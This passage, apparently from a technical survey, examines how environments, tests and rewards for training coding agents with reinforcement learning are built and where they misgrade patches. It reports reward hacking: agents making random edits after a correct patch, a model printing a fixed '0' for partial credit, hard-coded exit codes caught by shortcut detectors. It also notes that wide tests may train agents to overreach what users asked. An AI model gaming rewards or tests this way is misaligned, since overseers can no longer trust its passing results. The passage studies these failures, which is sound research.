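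For the full run, Chen and colleagues collected about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They removed very large changes and those without tests, and prioritized pull requests linked to an issue, which left about 1 million candidates. Each build ran on its own virtual machine, and 75.9% succeeded without a hack, giving 717,122 environments. They added 90,571 more from pull requests without a linked issue, using the title and description as the problem statement, for a total of 807,693.

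### Yields and costs

In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe OpenSWE, the result of a similar effort for Python alone. They also run a script with and without the fix, let the agent write new tests, and have another agent look for shortcuts such as an exit code hard-coded in the script. Much of their engineering went into avoiding network failures. They prepared base images for Python 2.7 and every version from 3.5 to 3.14, and copied each repository from local storage so that no build had to download it. They produced 45,320 environments in about two weeks on 64 machines.

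| Dataset | Candidates | Tasks accepted | Yield | Main conditions for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, by Jimenez and colleagues | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20% | At least one test goes from fail to pass; no naming errors in the log |
| SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov and colleagues | 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% | Every test that failed before the fix passes after it; no test breaks |
| SWE-rebench V2, by Badertdinov and colleagues | 583,809 | 32,079 | 5.5% | At least one test goes from fail to pass; models judge the issue clear; three identical runs |
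| SWE-Factory, by Guo and colleagues | 671 | 269 | 40% | People confirm the change from fail to pass |
| OpenSWE, by Fu and colleagues | 572,114 | 45,320 | 7.9% | Script fails, then passes; an agent finds no shortcut |
| SWE-Universe, by Chen and colleagues | about 1 million | 717,122 | 75.9% | Script fails, then passes; the detector finds no hack |

The yield column can't be read as a ranking, partly because the candidates differ. SWE-Factory's 671 issues come from 12 well-known projects, each with more than 2,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). OpenSWE accepts repositories with as few as five stars. SWE-rebench V2 began with 29.5 million pull requests and covers 20 languages, and for some of those languages it accepted projects with ten stars and one closed issue.

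The pipelines also differ in how they handle a failed build. SWE-rebench V2 drops every task from a repository after one failed attempt, while SWE-Universe starts afresh with each pull request and lets the agent keep revising. Its agent can also write its own test when the project's tests are difficult to run, which probably raises the yield. SWE-rebench V2 loses most of its candidates before it checks the clarity of issues and the stability of tests. Only 41,349 tasks, or 7% of the candidates, reach those filters.

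The costs are just as hard to compare. Guo and colleagues report 4.5 cents per task, but this is an average over every issue they attempted, so each of the 269 valid tasks cost about 11 cents. For SWE-rebench V2, the model calls used for installation cost about $1,900, or 6 cents for each task in the final dataset. That figure excludes 583,809 Docker builds, which took about 26,400 hours of computing, and 26 TiB of storage for the finished images.

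OpenSWE cost $891,000 to build, or nearly $20 per environment. It was probably this expensive mainly because Fu and colleagues had several agents work on each pull request, often in repeated rounds, whereas SWE-rebench V2 worked out the installation once per repository. They then spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks to identify and discard those that were impossible or too easy. About 9,000 environments, or one in five, remained in use.

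An environment that worked for its builders may also fail elsewhere. Fu and colleagues wanted to train on SWE-rebench for comparison, but some of its environments failed on their machines even with the reference fix. No patch, however good, can earn the reward in such an environment. Removing these environments reduced the dataset from about 21,300 tasks to 18,800.

Agents that build environments have improved since these datasets appeared, but the task is not solved. *EnvAgent* (November 2026) still describes building environments as a bottleneck. On 54 repositories, its specialised system built an average of 43.5 working environments, against 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The same researchers created the benchmark, so the size of the lead may not carry over to other projects.

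The projects that remain are also unrepresentative of software in general. SWE-rebench V2 requires everything to run in a single Docker container, which limits its coverage of systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue. A model trained on such a dataset gets little practice with these systems, which many companies run.

### What an accepted environment proves

If *V* is the script's verdict on a state of the code, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then an accepted script satisfies two conditions:

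$$V(\text{buggy code}) = 0 \qquad V(\text{code with the reference fix}) = 1$$

These conditions are useful because they show that the software installed, that the script can run, and that the reference fix changes its result. If the detector is right, they also show that the script executed some of the project's code. However, an agent in training will rarely produce either of these two states. It will write thousands of other patches, and the check does not directly establish whether *V* gives the right verdict on them.

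Script B for the duration bug, for example, runs real code and would get past the detector, but it does not run the old tests, so a patch that fixes "2h" and breaks "1h30m" would receive the full reward. With a single exit code, there is no separate PASS_TO_PASS list, so protection against breakage depends on which tests the agent put in the script.

One of the scripts that Chen and colleagues present as acceptable tests a fix to glyphsLib, a Python library for font files, by running the faulty code on artificial objects and checking that no error occurs. If that is all it checks, a patch that hides the error and returns a wrong result would pass too.

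The training results suggest that these scripts are right often enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on rewards from their environments, and its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a separate benchmark, rose from about 32% to 42%. Training could produce a gain like this even if the scripts accepted a fair number of wrong patches, so the result does not show how common such errors are.

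The check also relies on the reference fix being correct. Fu and colleagues found a task in which the issue requires the program to compare a commit's full identifier, but the tests pass if it compares only the first seven characters.

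## How a pass or a fail changes the model

Because training compares each attempt with others at the same task, the effect of a pass depends on how many of the others passed too. The most common way to make this comparison is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which turns the reward *r*ᵢ of each attempt *i* in a group into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

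Here mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the steps in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) apply the same advantage to every token (word fragment) that the model wrote during the attempt.

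### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the duration bug and two of them pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Grading mistakes change these numbers:

| What happens in the group of eight | Each attempt that passes | Each attempt that fails |
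|---|---|---|
| Two correct patches pass | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One of the two correct patches wrongly fails | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Two correct patches and one wrong patch pass | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| All eight fail, or all eight pass | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the correct patch that failed the tests gets −0.38, the same as the six patches that fixed nothing, so training makes a correct solution less likely. The other correct patch is reinforced more strongly than in the first row. If it passed only because it happened to use the function name that the test calls, training reinforces that name along with the fix. In the third row, the wrong patch that passed gets the same +1.29 as the two correct ones.

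Grading errors do the most damage on hard tasks. If all eight patches are wrong but the tests accept one, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If only one patch is correct and the tests reject it, the model learns nothing from the task.

Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which magnifies rare outcomes. Together AI and the Agentica research team left out the division when training their coding agent *DeepSWE* (2025), so that very hard and very easy tasks would not get extra influence. Without the division, the values in the first row would be +0.75 and −0.25.

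A grader can make quite a few mistakes before training stops working. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average difference in advantage between good and bad attempts:

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1 - \text{false-negative rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the grader rejects 20% of correct patches and accepts 10% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7, and training still moves towards correct patches, only more slowly. At *J* = 0 the rewards contain no information about correctness.

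Experiments with deliberately added errors roughly agree. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks with a clean grader, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak unit-test score of 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.869 when both were 30%, but its results do not show which kind of error is worse.

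These experiments add errors at random, whereas a flawed test produces the same error every time. A test that calls `split_units` rejects every correct patch that lacks a function of that name, and more attempts will not average out the error. Flawed tests therefore probably do more damage than the tolerance for random errors suggests.

### One number for a whole attempt

The reward is *sparse*: it comes only at the end of an attempt and contains very little information. In *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the average attempt with the agent program OpenHands grew during training from 47 to 83 turns and from about 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If the agent finds the right file, writes a good fix and then spoils it with a later edit, training discourages the good steps along with the bad one.

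A pass can also reinforce pointless edits. Together AI describes agents that write a correct patch within ten steps, then change random files and still pass. The developers believe that rewarding such attempts can eventually make training collapse. They therefore ignore any attempt that reaches the time, length or step limit, so the agent earns a reward only when it deliberately submits.

Other developers treat these attempts differently. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with each step beyond a threshold. Du and colleagues keep the test result when an agent reaches its turn or token limit, and discard only attempts that failed for technical reasons. Those made up 2% to 7% of all attempts, depending on the agent program.

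A sparse reward also wastes a lot of computing, because a group in which every attempt gets the same reward teaches nothing. If each of *G* attempts passes with probability *q*, this happens with probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

A group of eight attempts at a task is uninformative if all eight pass or all eight fail. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, put the chance of this at 43% when the model solves the task 10% of the time and 66% when it solves it 5% of the time. At 1%, the chance would be 92%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 95% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 5% of the time.

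The problem can therefore get worse as the model improves. In the OpenHands run by Du and colleagues, the share of groups without variation rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, mainly because the model was solving more tasks on all eight attempts. Attempts took about 15 minutes on average, and by the end about half of them contributed nothing to training. Developers usually drop such groups and try to choose tasks of suitable difficulty beforehand.

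### Partial credit

Rewarding the share of tests that pass would be a poor remedy on SWE-bench tasks. On a task with the median numbers of tests, one FAIL_TO_PASS and 51 PASS_TO_PASS, an agent that changes nothing passes 51 of the 52 and earns 0.98. An agent that fixes the issue but breaks two old tests earns 0.96, so training favours changing nothing unless another attempt in the group passes every test.

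Xu and colleagues tried this reward on a 30-billion-parameter model, and its performance soon collapsed. Besides the large number of PASS_TO_PASS tests, they blame repeated tests of the same function and easy tests. A project may have 100 tests for one function and one for another, so a patch can score well by getting only the first function right. Most tests also pass on nearly every patch, which leaves little of the reward for the difficult tests.

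The CodeLift method recalculates the weight of each test for every group of attempts. Tests with the same results across all patches count as one, and so do patches with the same results across all tests. A test's weight rises with the number of kinds of patch that fail it, and a test that every patch passes gets no weight.

The three patches for the "2h0m" complaint show how the rules differ. There were four relevant tests, one of them FAIL_TO_PASS:

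| Reward rule | A: correct | B: fixes "2h0m" but breaks "1h30m" | C: changes only a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all tests passed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CodeLift weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of FAIL_TO_PASS tests, or 0 if an old test breaks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

CodeLift also grades the code at points where the agent stopped to run its own tests, so an early improvement can earn credit even if a later edit ruins it. This requires more test runs. The full method raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 38.3%, compared with 34.6% for all-or-nothing rewards. Three simpler corrections to the pass rate reached about 34.5% to 35.6%, so partial credit by itself helped little or not at all there. It helped more on the harder Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, where one of those corrections reached 19.5%, compared with 16.5% for all-or-nothing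 rewards.

Mehta and colleagues use the rule in the table's last row. An agent that passes three of 12 FAIL_TO_PASS tests earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks one of 100 old tests earns zero, so it can't gain reward by breaking old behaviour to add new behaviour. Experts wrote the tasks for this work with many separately testable requirements. The rule would make less difference on ordinary SWE-bench tasks. At least half of those have a single FAIL_TO_PASS test, and with only one such test the rule is identical to the all-or-nothing rule.

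Any partial reward also gives the model an easier target than the full solution. *Agnostics* (2025), which trained a model on programming puzzles, gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong answer. The model learned to submit programs that printed a fixed value such as "0" regardless of the problem.

### What training runs have achieved

These four runs all start from models whose weights are public:

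| Run | Starting model | Training tasks | Reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 4,500 | All or nothing | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B | 7,249 | All or nothing, minus a length penalty | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B | 2,699 | All or nothing | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 70.4% |
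| Mehta and colleagues, 2026 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 1,700 | Partial credit | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |

The developers trained DeepSWE with reinforcement learning alone. Each step used 64 tasks with eight attempts each, so 512 containers ran at once. About 200 steps took six days on 64 H100 GPUs. To save time, the developers gave the tests five minutes instead of the 30 allowed in the official SWE-bench evaluation, so a correct patch could fail if the test suite was slow. They also tried two other collections of tasks but saw little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed.

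Golubev and colleagues began with a model that often got the format of its commands wrong. They had it attempt each task ten times, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed and trained it to reproduce them. This step, *rejection fine-tuning*, raised the score from 11.4% to 20.5%. They then switched to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of attempts that all received the same reward, again with ten attempts per task. The score rose to 35.7%, and to 39.0% after a second stage with longer attempts and harder tasks.

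Chen and colleagues used the SWE-Universe environments in both ways. They trained Qwen3-Next on 500,000 successful attempts at the tasks by another model, and Qwen3-Next's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61%. For reinforcement learning, they first removed tasks that the starting model found too easy or too hard. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, reached 75.3% after they applied their method to it, but there is no matching earlier score to show how much the environments contributed.

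*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failed attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with an all-or-nothing reward. Within 30 steps, the model's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Nearly every group of attempts consisted entirely of failures, so there was almost nothing to reinforce.

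Verma revised the set-up five times. Changes to the algorithm, together with small rewards for things like running commands and producing a patch, kept the last version stable for 146 steps, but it solved no more bugs than before. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The extra rewards made some attempts score higher than others, but for activity rather than for fixing bugs.

Verma blames the failure mainly on the sparse reward, then on the misdirected extra rewards and the limits of a model that size. Size alone can't explain it, because Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained another 14-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and reached 36.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Their model already solved about 23% of the benchmark before training, and they had 3,472 tasks to train on. If all tasks were equally hard, a 23% success rate would mean that all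 eight attempts in a group got the same reward only 12% of the time, compared with 66% at Verma's 5%.

The failure supports Verma's broader view that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do and doesn't give it new abilities. Other runs make it less certain that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. The model trained by Golubev and colleagues solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in ten tries after rejection fine-tuning, and 58.4% after reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle the question, because the earlier model might have solved some of the additional tasks if given 100 tries.

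Recent runs start from much stronger models and so have less room to improve. Du and colleagues gained 6.4 points by training with OpenHands, and 5.8 and 9.4 points with two other agent programs. The agents also became more careful. After training, they reread a file they had changed in 98.1% of OpenHands attempts, up from 73.6%. *ExecCritic* (2026) reached 72.6% with the same 35-billion-parameter starting model, but it also trained a separate model to write tests that help the agent revise its patch. All these scores are well below the best closed model's 97%.

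The newest large run, by Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI, trained a trillion-parameter model in a single pass over 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. Besides the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, the model's score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. The starting model's failed attempts on that benchmark still passed a median of 86% of the target tests. Partial credit can distinguish such near misses, but no comparison run used all-or-nothing rewards, so the gain may come as much from the expert-written tasks as from the reward.

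### Adding other signals to the tests

A *reward model* is a language model that judges attempts, and it can supply a score where tests give only a zero or a one. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained one to read a complete attempt and estimate the probability *s* that it resolved the issue. They add this estimate to the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if they fail} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if the agent did not finish} \end{cases}$$

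A passing patch still never scores lower than a failing one, but failing patches no longer all score the same. In the earlier group of eight, where one of two correct patches wrongly fails, if the reward model gives correct patches 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, the correct patch that failed earns 0.9 while the other failures earn 0.1. Its advantage rises from −0.38 to +0.77. The combined reward helps less with false positives, since a wrong patch that passes the tests still earns more than a correct one that fails them.

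With this combined reward, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% with tests alone. The difference is only 15 tasks, but the combined reward also gave better results on four other benchmarks. Using the reward model without tests led to faster progress at first but weaker results later.

Using a reward model adds a second model that can itself be wrong. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several patches. Training was steady with one but collapsed with the other, because its scores did not match how often patches were actually correct. The reward model also learned from attempts the researchers had labelled by running tests, so it may have learned some of the tests' mistakes.

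R4P goes further and replaces the tests with a trained model. In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained R4P to read an issue with four proposed patches and decide which are correct by comparing them. It takes about a second per patch, about 50 times faster than running tests, and needs no environment. Developers could therefore train on issues whose projects have no usable tests.

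R4P's verdicts were right 72.2% of the time on a set in which about half the patches were correct. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* gives a *J* of only about 0.44 for that accuracy. An agent trained on these verdicts alone still improved by 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, to 26.2%. DeepSWE reached 42.2% from the same starting model, Qwen3-32B, but its agent could run code, while R4P's could only search and edit, so the difference is not all due to the reward.

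A reward can also target individual steps. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives extra credit for the tests that an agent writes for itself, and its model resolved 43.0% of 270 held-out tasks, compared with 39.6% when only the final result counted. When the researchers shuffled the credit among steps, the score was 40.0%, which suggests that the gain depends on which steps get the credit. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a reward based on a ranking of how the agent behaved during each attempt, and reports a gain from 32.1% to 34.7%.

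Li and colleagues measure the value of a step by comparing it with an alternative. They choose up to four points in an attempt where the model was uncertain, preferring points where it edited a file. At each one, they restore the environment, have the model take a different action and let it continue to the end. The advantage of the original step is the original reward minus the replay's reward. The step gets +1 if the original attempt passed and the replay failed, and −1 if the reverse happened. A group in which all the original attempts failed can therefore still provide a training signal if a replay succeeds.

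Given 40 hours on the same eight processors, this method reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified and ordinary GRPO reached 36.7%. It spends much of that time on replays, and it works only if the software can restore an environment quickly and exactly. In a smaller experiment, its lead shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4 when restoring and replaying took twice as long, and disappeared when they took four times as long. The replays also rely on the same tests as the original attempts, so a wrong patch that passes in a replay can train the model to avoid a good step.

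## When the issue does not say what the tests demand

Nearly every training method described so far relies on the tests to recognise a correct patch. This works only if the agent can infer from the issue and the code what the tests will check. In many tasks it can't, because the tests depend on decisions made after the issue was written.

### How issues and tests come apart

Typically, a user opens an issue to describe a problem, often without knowing the cause, and the maintainers and contributors work out what to do about it in comments and code review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces many faulty tasks to these long exchanges. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one change and have no reason to make them accept every other solution.

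A training task includes the original issue text and the final tests but leaves out most of what people agreed on in between. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a SymPy task in which a maintainer found the issue unclear and asked for more detail. The user then posted code with the key information, but the agent sees only the original text. In six other tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the later discussion raised a new problem, and the pull request addressed that problem.

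### Four tasks that reject sound patches

In task 14520, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that `TfidfVectorizer`, which turns text into numbers, accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it, and wonders whether they have missed something. A reasonable programmer might make the option work, but the maintainers chose to deprecate it, which means warning users that it will be removed. The test checks that the warning contains the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence about version 0.24. A patch that makes `copy` work therefore fails, and so does one that deprecates the option with a differently worded warning. The maintainers settled the wording in the pull request, which, as OpenAI points out, the agent can't see.

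Task 4551 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that give the type of a value, and the user would like to see `a : String` in the diagram. The tests contain this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
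```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`, which the pull request introduced. An agent could handle the type hints elsewhere in the code and produce the right diagram, but Python would stop at this line and run none of the tests in the file.

The comments on the GitHub issue *Use Python type hints for UML generation* would not have helped. A volunteer asks for design guidance, and a maintainer suggests reading the existing code and a recent change to it. Only the commit message records the decision to move the type-hint logic into `utils.py` as reusable functions. It also mentions marking some attributes as optional, depending on their default value. The example in the issue has such a default, so even the output it requests seems to differ from what the merged code produces.

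SymPy task 18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds every *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. An agent can fix this with a small check. But the pull request resolved three issues, and the task includes the text of only one. The merged change also made the function work when *p* is not prime, which takes considerably more mathematics. OpenAI found that models often fixed the stated bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. Wang and colleagues found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the pull request resolves several issues but the task includes only one.

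Task 14725 comes from an issue about Django's model formsets, which let people edit several database records on one page but have no way to prevent them from adding new ones. The tests turn on this restriction with a new parameter, `edit_only`. If an agent builds the same feature but calls the parameter `allow_new`, the test's call raises an error and the patch fails. An agent could plausibly guess the name because the issue uses the phrase "edit only", but the issue doesn't require it.

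### Why the name filter missed them

SWE-bench's filter for `ImportError` and `AttributeError` should have removed the pylint task. The logs OpenAI shows for failed patches contain an `ImportError`, and the base commit also lacks the function, so the run before the fix should have produced the same error. Either nobody applied the filter to this task or the original log lacked the error, but it is unknown which.

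The filter missed the Django task because it does not check for `TypeError`, which Python raises when code passes a parameter that a function doesn't have. The scikit-learn and SymPy tests fail with a missing warning or a wrong answer, so no search for error names could tell them apart from fair tests.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

OpenAI calls a test *narrow* if it enforces a particular implementation and *wide* if it checks behaviour that the issue does not mention. The pylint and Django tests are narrow because they require particular names, while the SymPy tests are wide because they cover two more bugs. The scikit-learn test is both, because it checks for a warning that the issue does not mention and accepts only one wording of that warning.

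A test can check more than the exact example in the issue and still be fair. Suppose the pull request for the "2h" crash had contained these three tests:

| Hidden test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `parse_duration("5h")` gives 300 | Fair | It is the same bug with a different number |
| `split_units("2h")` gives `("2", "0")` | Narrow | Only the reference fix has this helper function |
| `parse_duration("45m")` gives 45 | Wide | The issue is about missing minutes, not missing hours |

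Some programmers would object to the last verdict, since anyone repairing the function might well check for missing hours too. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, propose deciding such cases by asking whether the tests would accept every correct fix written by competent developers who know the project and have read the issue but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Under this criterion, a test may require a standard type of error, because a careful reader would expect it, but not a particular error message when others would do just as well.

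By this standard, another Django task is unfair even to an agent that studies the code. In task 16667, a date-selection form crashes when someone enters an enormous year, and the test requires the repaired code to return "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the form already returns whatever the user entered. An agent that followed this pattern would fix the crash but fail the test.

In its later audit, OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and moved wide tests into a category called "underspecified prompts", which treats wide tests as a fault in the issue. Either the issue or the tests can be at fault, since the SymPy tests would be fair if the task included all three issues.

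These mismatches also occur in training data. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the issue reports that a program's help text omits an option. A function called `usage` prints this text, but the test passes only if `usage` returns the text as a value, as it does in the reference fix. A patch that adds the missing option but still prints the text fixes the reported problem and earns no reward.

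Task descriptions written for a benchmark can have the same problem as recycled issues. The *DeepSWE* team wrote and reviewed its benchmark's descriptions itself, but *TestJack* (2026) classes 29 of the 113 as underspecified, meaning that they omit something the reference solution does and most otherwise successful models leave out.

### What such a task teaches

The model most likely learns nothing from such a task, because every attempt fails. Badertdinov and colleagues labelled tasks that have known problems, such as unstated names, links to outside documents, and tests that fail because of changes elsewhere in the code. They compared these with unlabelled tasks matched for language and size of change. GLM-4.7 solved 28% of the unlabelled tasks on a single attempt, but only 4% of the labelled ones. If all tasks within each group were equally hard, eight attempts at a task would all get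 the same reward 7% of the time for unlabelled tasks and 72% for labelled ones.

When an attempt does pass, Aggarwal and Hu suggest that the agent may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the repository, or remembered it from earlier training. Inference is a useful skill because programmers are supposed to follow a project's conventions. The agent learns much less from a lucky guess, although training reinforces it just as strongly.

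A model may pass these tests from memory, because the missing details often appear in later versions of the same project. Debian's *test_utils.py*, a copy of pylint's tests from a later release, still calls `get_annotation`, so a model that has read this file could recall the name. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve a problem they have seen before, because they know details that the issue omits. GPT-5.2, for example, recalled `edit_only`. Rewarding such attempts would train a model to rely on what it remembers about well-known projects, which helps little with a company's private code.

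Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to look for overspecified tests. Both models flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine, over details such as a fixed order or an exact error message. Nearly all the top agents passed those tests anyway. The agents may share ordinary programming habits with the maintainers, or they may remember the code, and it is hard to tell which. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the repository, but they have not yet run the experiment.

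Training on wide tests might also lead an agent to do more than the user requested. On the SymPy task, an agent can earn the reward only by extending the function well beyond the reported bug. No experiment has isolated this effect, but it would be undesirable in an assistant that edits other people's code.

In the closest experiment on training, Liu and colleagues trained the same model twice, once on 7,500 tasks in which the issue, tests and reference fix agreed, and once on 7,500 taken mostly from those they had rejected. The model trained on the selected tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two. By step 250, it solved 35.3% of its training tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 23.8% in the other run. However, the rejected tasks had several kinds of fault, most commonly tests that were too lenient. The experiment therefore supports removing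 mismatched tasks in general, but it doesn't show how much harm narrow and wide tests do.

### Repairing the description

One remedy is to add the missing requirement to the issue. Liu and colleagues had a language model compare each issue with its tests and reference fix, try alternative patches, and rewrite the issue if it left out something the tests required. The model rewrote the issues for 1,233 of the 7,500 tasks they kept.

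One of these came from cookiecutter, a program that creates project folders from templates. The issue reports that cookiecutter deletes a user's existing files when a *hook*, a script that runs during the process, fails. Two of the three FAIL_TO_PASS tests check that the files also survive a failure caused by an undefined variable in the template. A patch that fixed only the reported problem passed one of the three tests and got no reward. The rewritten issue requires the files to survive any failure once cookiecutter has started on the folder.

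This kind of rewriting works when the missing requirement is something a user might plausibly want. It is less suitable for the `usage` example, where adding "the function must return a string" would make the task solvable but also turn an incidental detail of the reference fix into a requirement. Liu and colleagues dropped 3,143 tasks whose tests required such details, 17.6% of those they examined. Rewriting can also give away part of the solution. The model was told to avoid this, but no second model checked its work.

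A more limited fix lists the names that the tests use. *SWE-Bench Pro* adds a list of requirements and a description of the *interface*, meaning the functions and classes that the tests call, with their inputs. Badertdinov and colleagues generate similar interface descriptions automatically for their training tasks. For the pylint task, such a description would include `get_annotation` and the file it belongs in.

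With an interface description, the agent no longer has to guess the name, or decide where to make the change and how to divide up the code. On a large project, those decisions can be much of the work. The description also leaves out hidden warning text and bugs the issue doesn't mention, which is why *SWE-Bench Pro* has the separate list of requirements. Even with both additions, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, for reasons that include overly strict tests.

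Developers can also discard the issue and have a model write a new description from the pull request. Badertdinov and colleagues did this for more than 120,000 additional tasks. This method can supply many more tasks, because only about 806,000 of the 8.6 million pull requests they found with tests also had a linked issue. However, the model sees the reference fix as it writes, so its description may reveal too much of it. Of 509 descriptions checked, 23.0% contained some implementation detail that was missing from a trusted description of the same task, and 2.4% gave away the solution. They therefore offer these tasks as a larger but less reliable collection.

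Too much information can make a task useless for training even when a person wrote the issue. Fu and colleagues show an issue that names both the file to edit and the text to replace, so almost any capable agent will solve it every time.

For the Scale-SWE dataset, one model writes the tests, under a rule that they must not directly call functions introduced by the fix, and another writes the issue from those tests. According to Liu and colleagues, 11.8% of the Scale-SWE tasks they kept needed rewriting, compared with 26.6% of those from SWE-rebench V2. Overly restrictive tests still led them to reject 18% of all the Scale-SWE tasks they examined.

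### Loosening the tests or dropping the task

The other option is to change the tests instead of the issue. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of 108 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they had flagged as overspecified. They accepted new tests only if these still failed on the original code and still passed with the reference fix and with other patches that had passed before. This worked for 93 tasks, usually with changes to about a dozen lines or fewer. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only FAIL_TO_PASS tests, and 61% passed.

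Some of those patches probably passed because the new tests were too weak. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither of their judges had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. Many of the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related case. One loosened pylint test accepts any absolute file path containing the name "pylint", including obviously wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`. In training, a test like this would replace a false negative with a false positive. Aggarwal and Hu regraded existing patches and did not train a model on the loosened tests.

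Dropping the task avoids these risks and takes the least work, if someone can identify which tasks to drop. A simple method is to remove every task that a model fails repeatedly, as Fu and colleagues did when they filtered OpenSWE by difficulty. But this also removes tasks that are fair but hard, which a stronger model will need later. Dropping every task whose tests require a name the issue doesn't state would remove many feature requests, as SWE-bench's filter does.

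### Are real requests not vague too?

People who use coding agents seldom write complete specifications, and training on vague tasks may teach agents to cope with this. That is a good reason to keep a vague task if the surrounding code settles the missing detail. When OpenAI audited *SWE-Bench Pro*, it gave its reviewing agents access to each repository so that they would not fault a task for omitting a detail an agent could find in nearby code.

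But people judge the response to a vague request by looking at the result, not by running a hidden test that accepts only one answer. Someone who asks for type hints in a diagram won't care what the function is called, and will ask for a change if the diagram isn't quite right. After the pylint fix was released, for example, a user wrote that the case in the issue now worked but that the diagram did not draw a connection between two related classes. A contributor opened a new issue for it. If a test in a training task had covered that connection, the agent could have lost the whole reward for missing it.

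Unlike a programmer, an agent in a standard training task has nobody to ask when a request is unclear. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies clarification by removing selected information from SWE-bench Verified issues to create three vaguer versions of each. Because the researchers know what they removed, they can check whether a question would recover it. In the pylint task, the agent would have to ask what the maintainers plan to call a function that does not exist yet.

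## When the tests accept a wrong fix

Unclear issues mostly cause correct patches to fail. Weak tests cause the opposite error, in which a wrong patch earns the reward.

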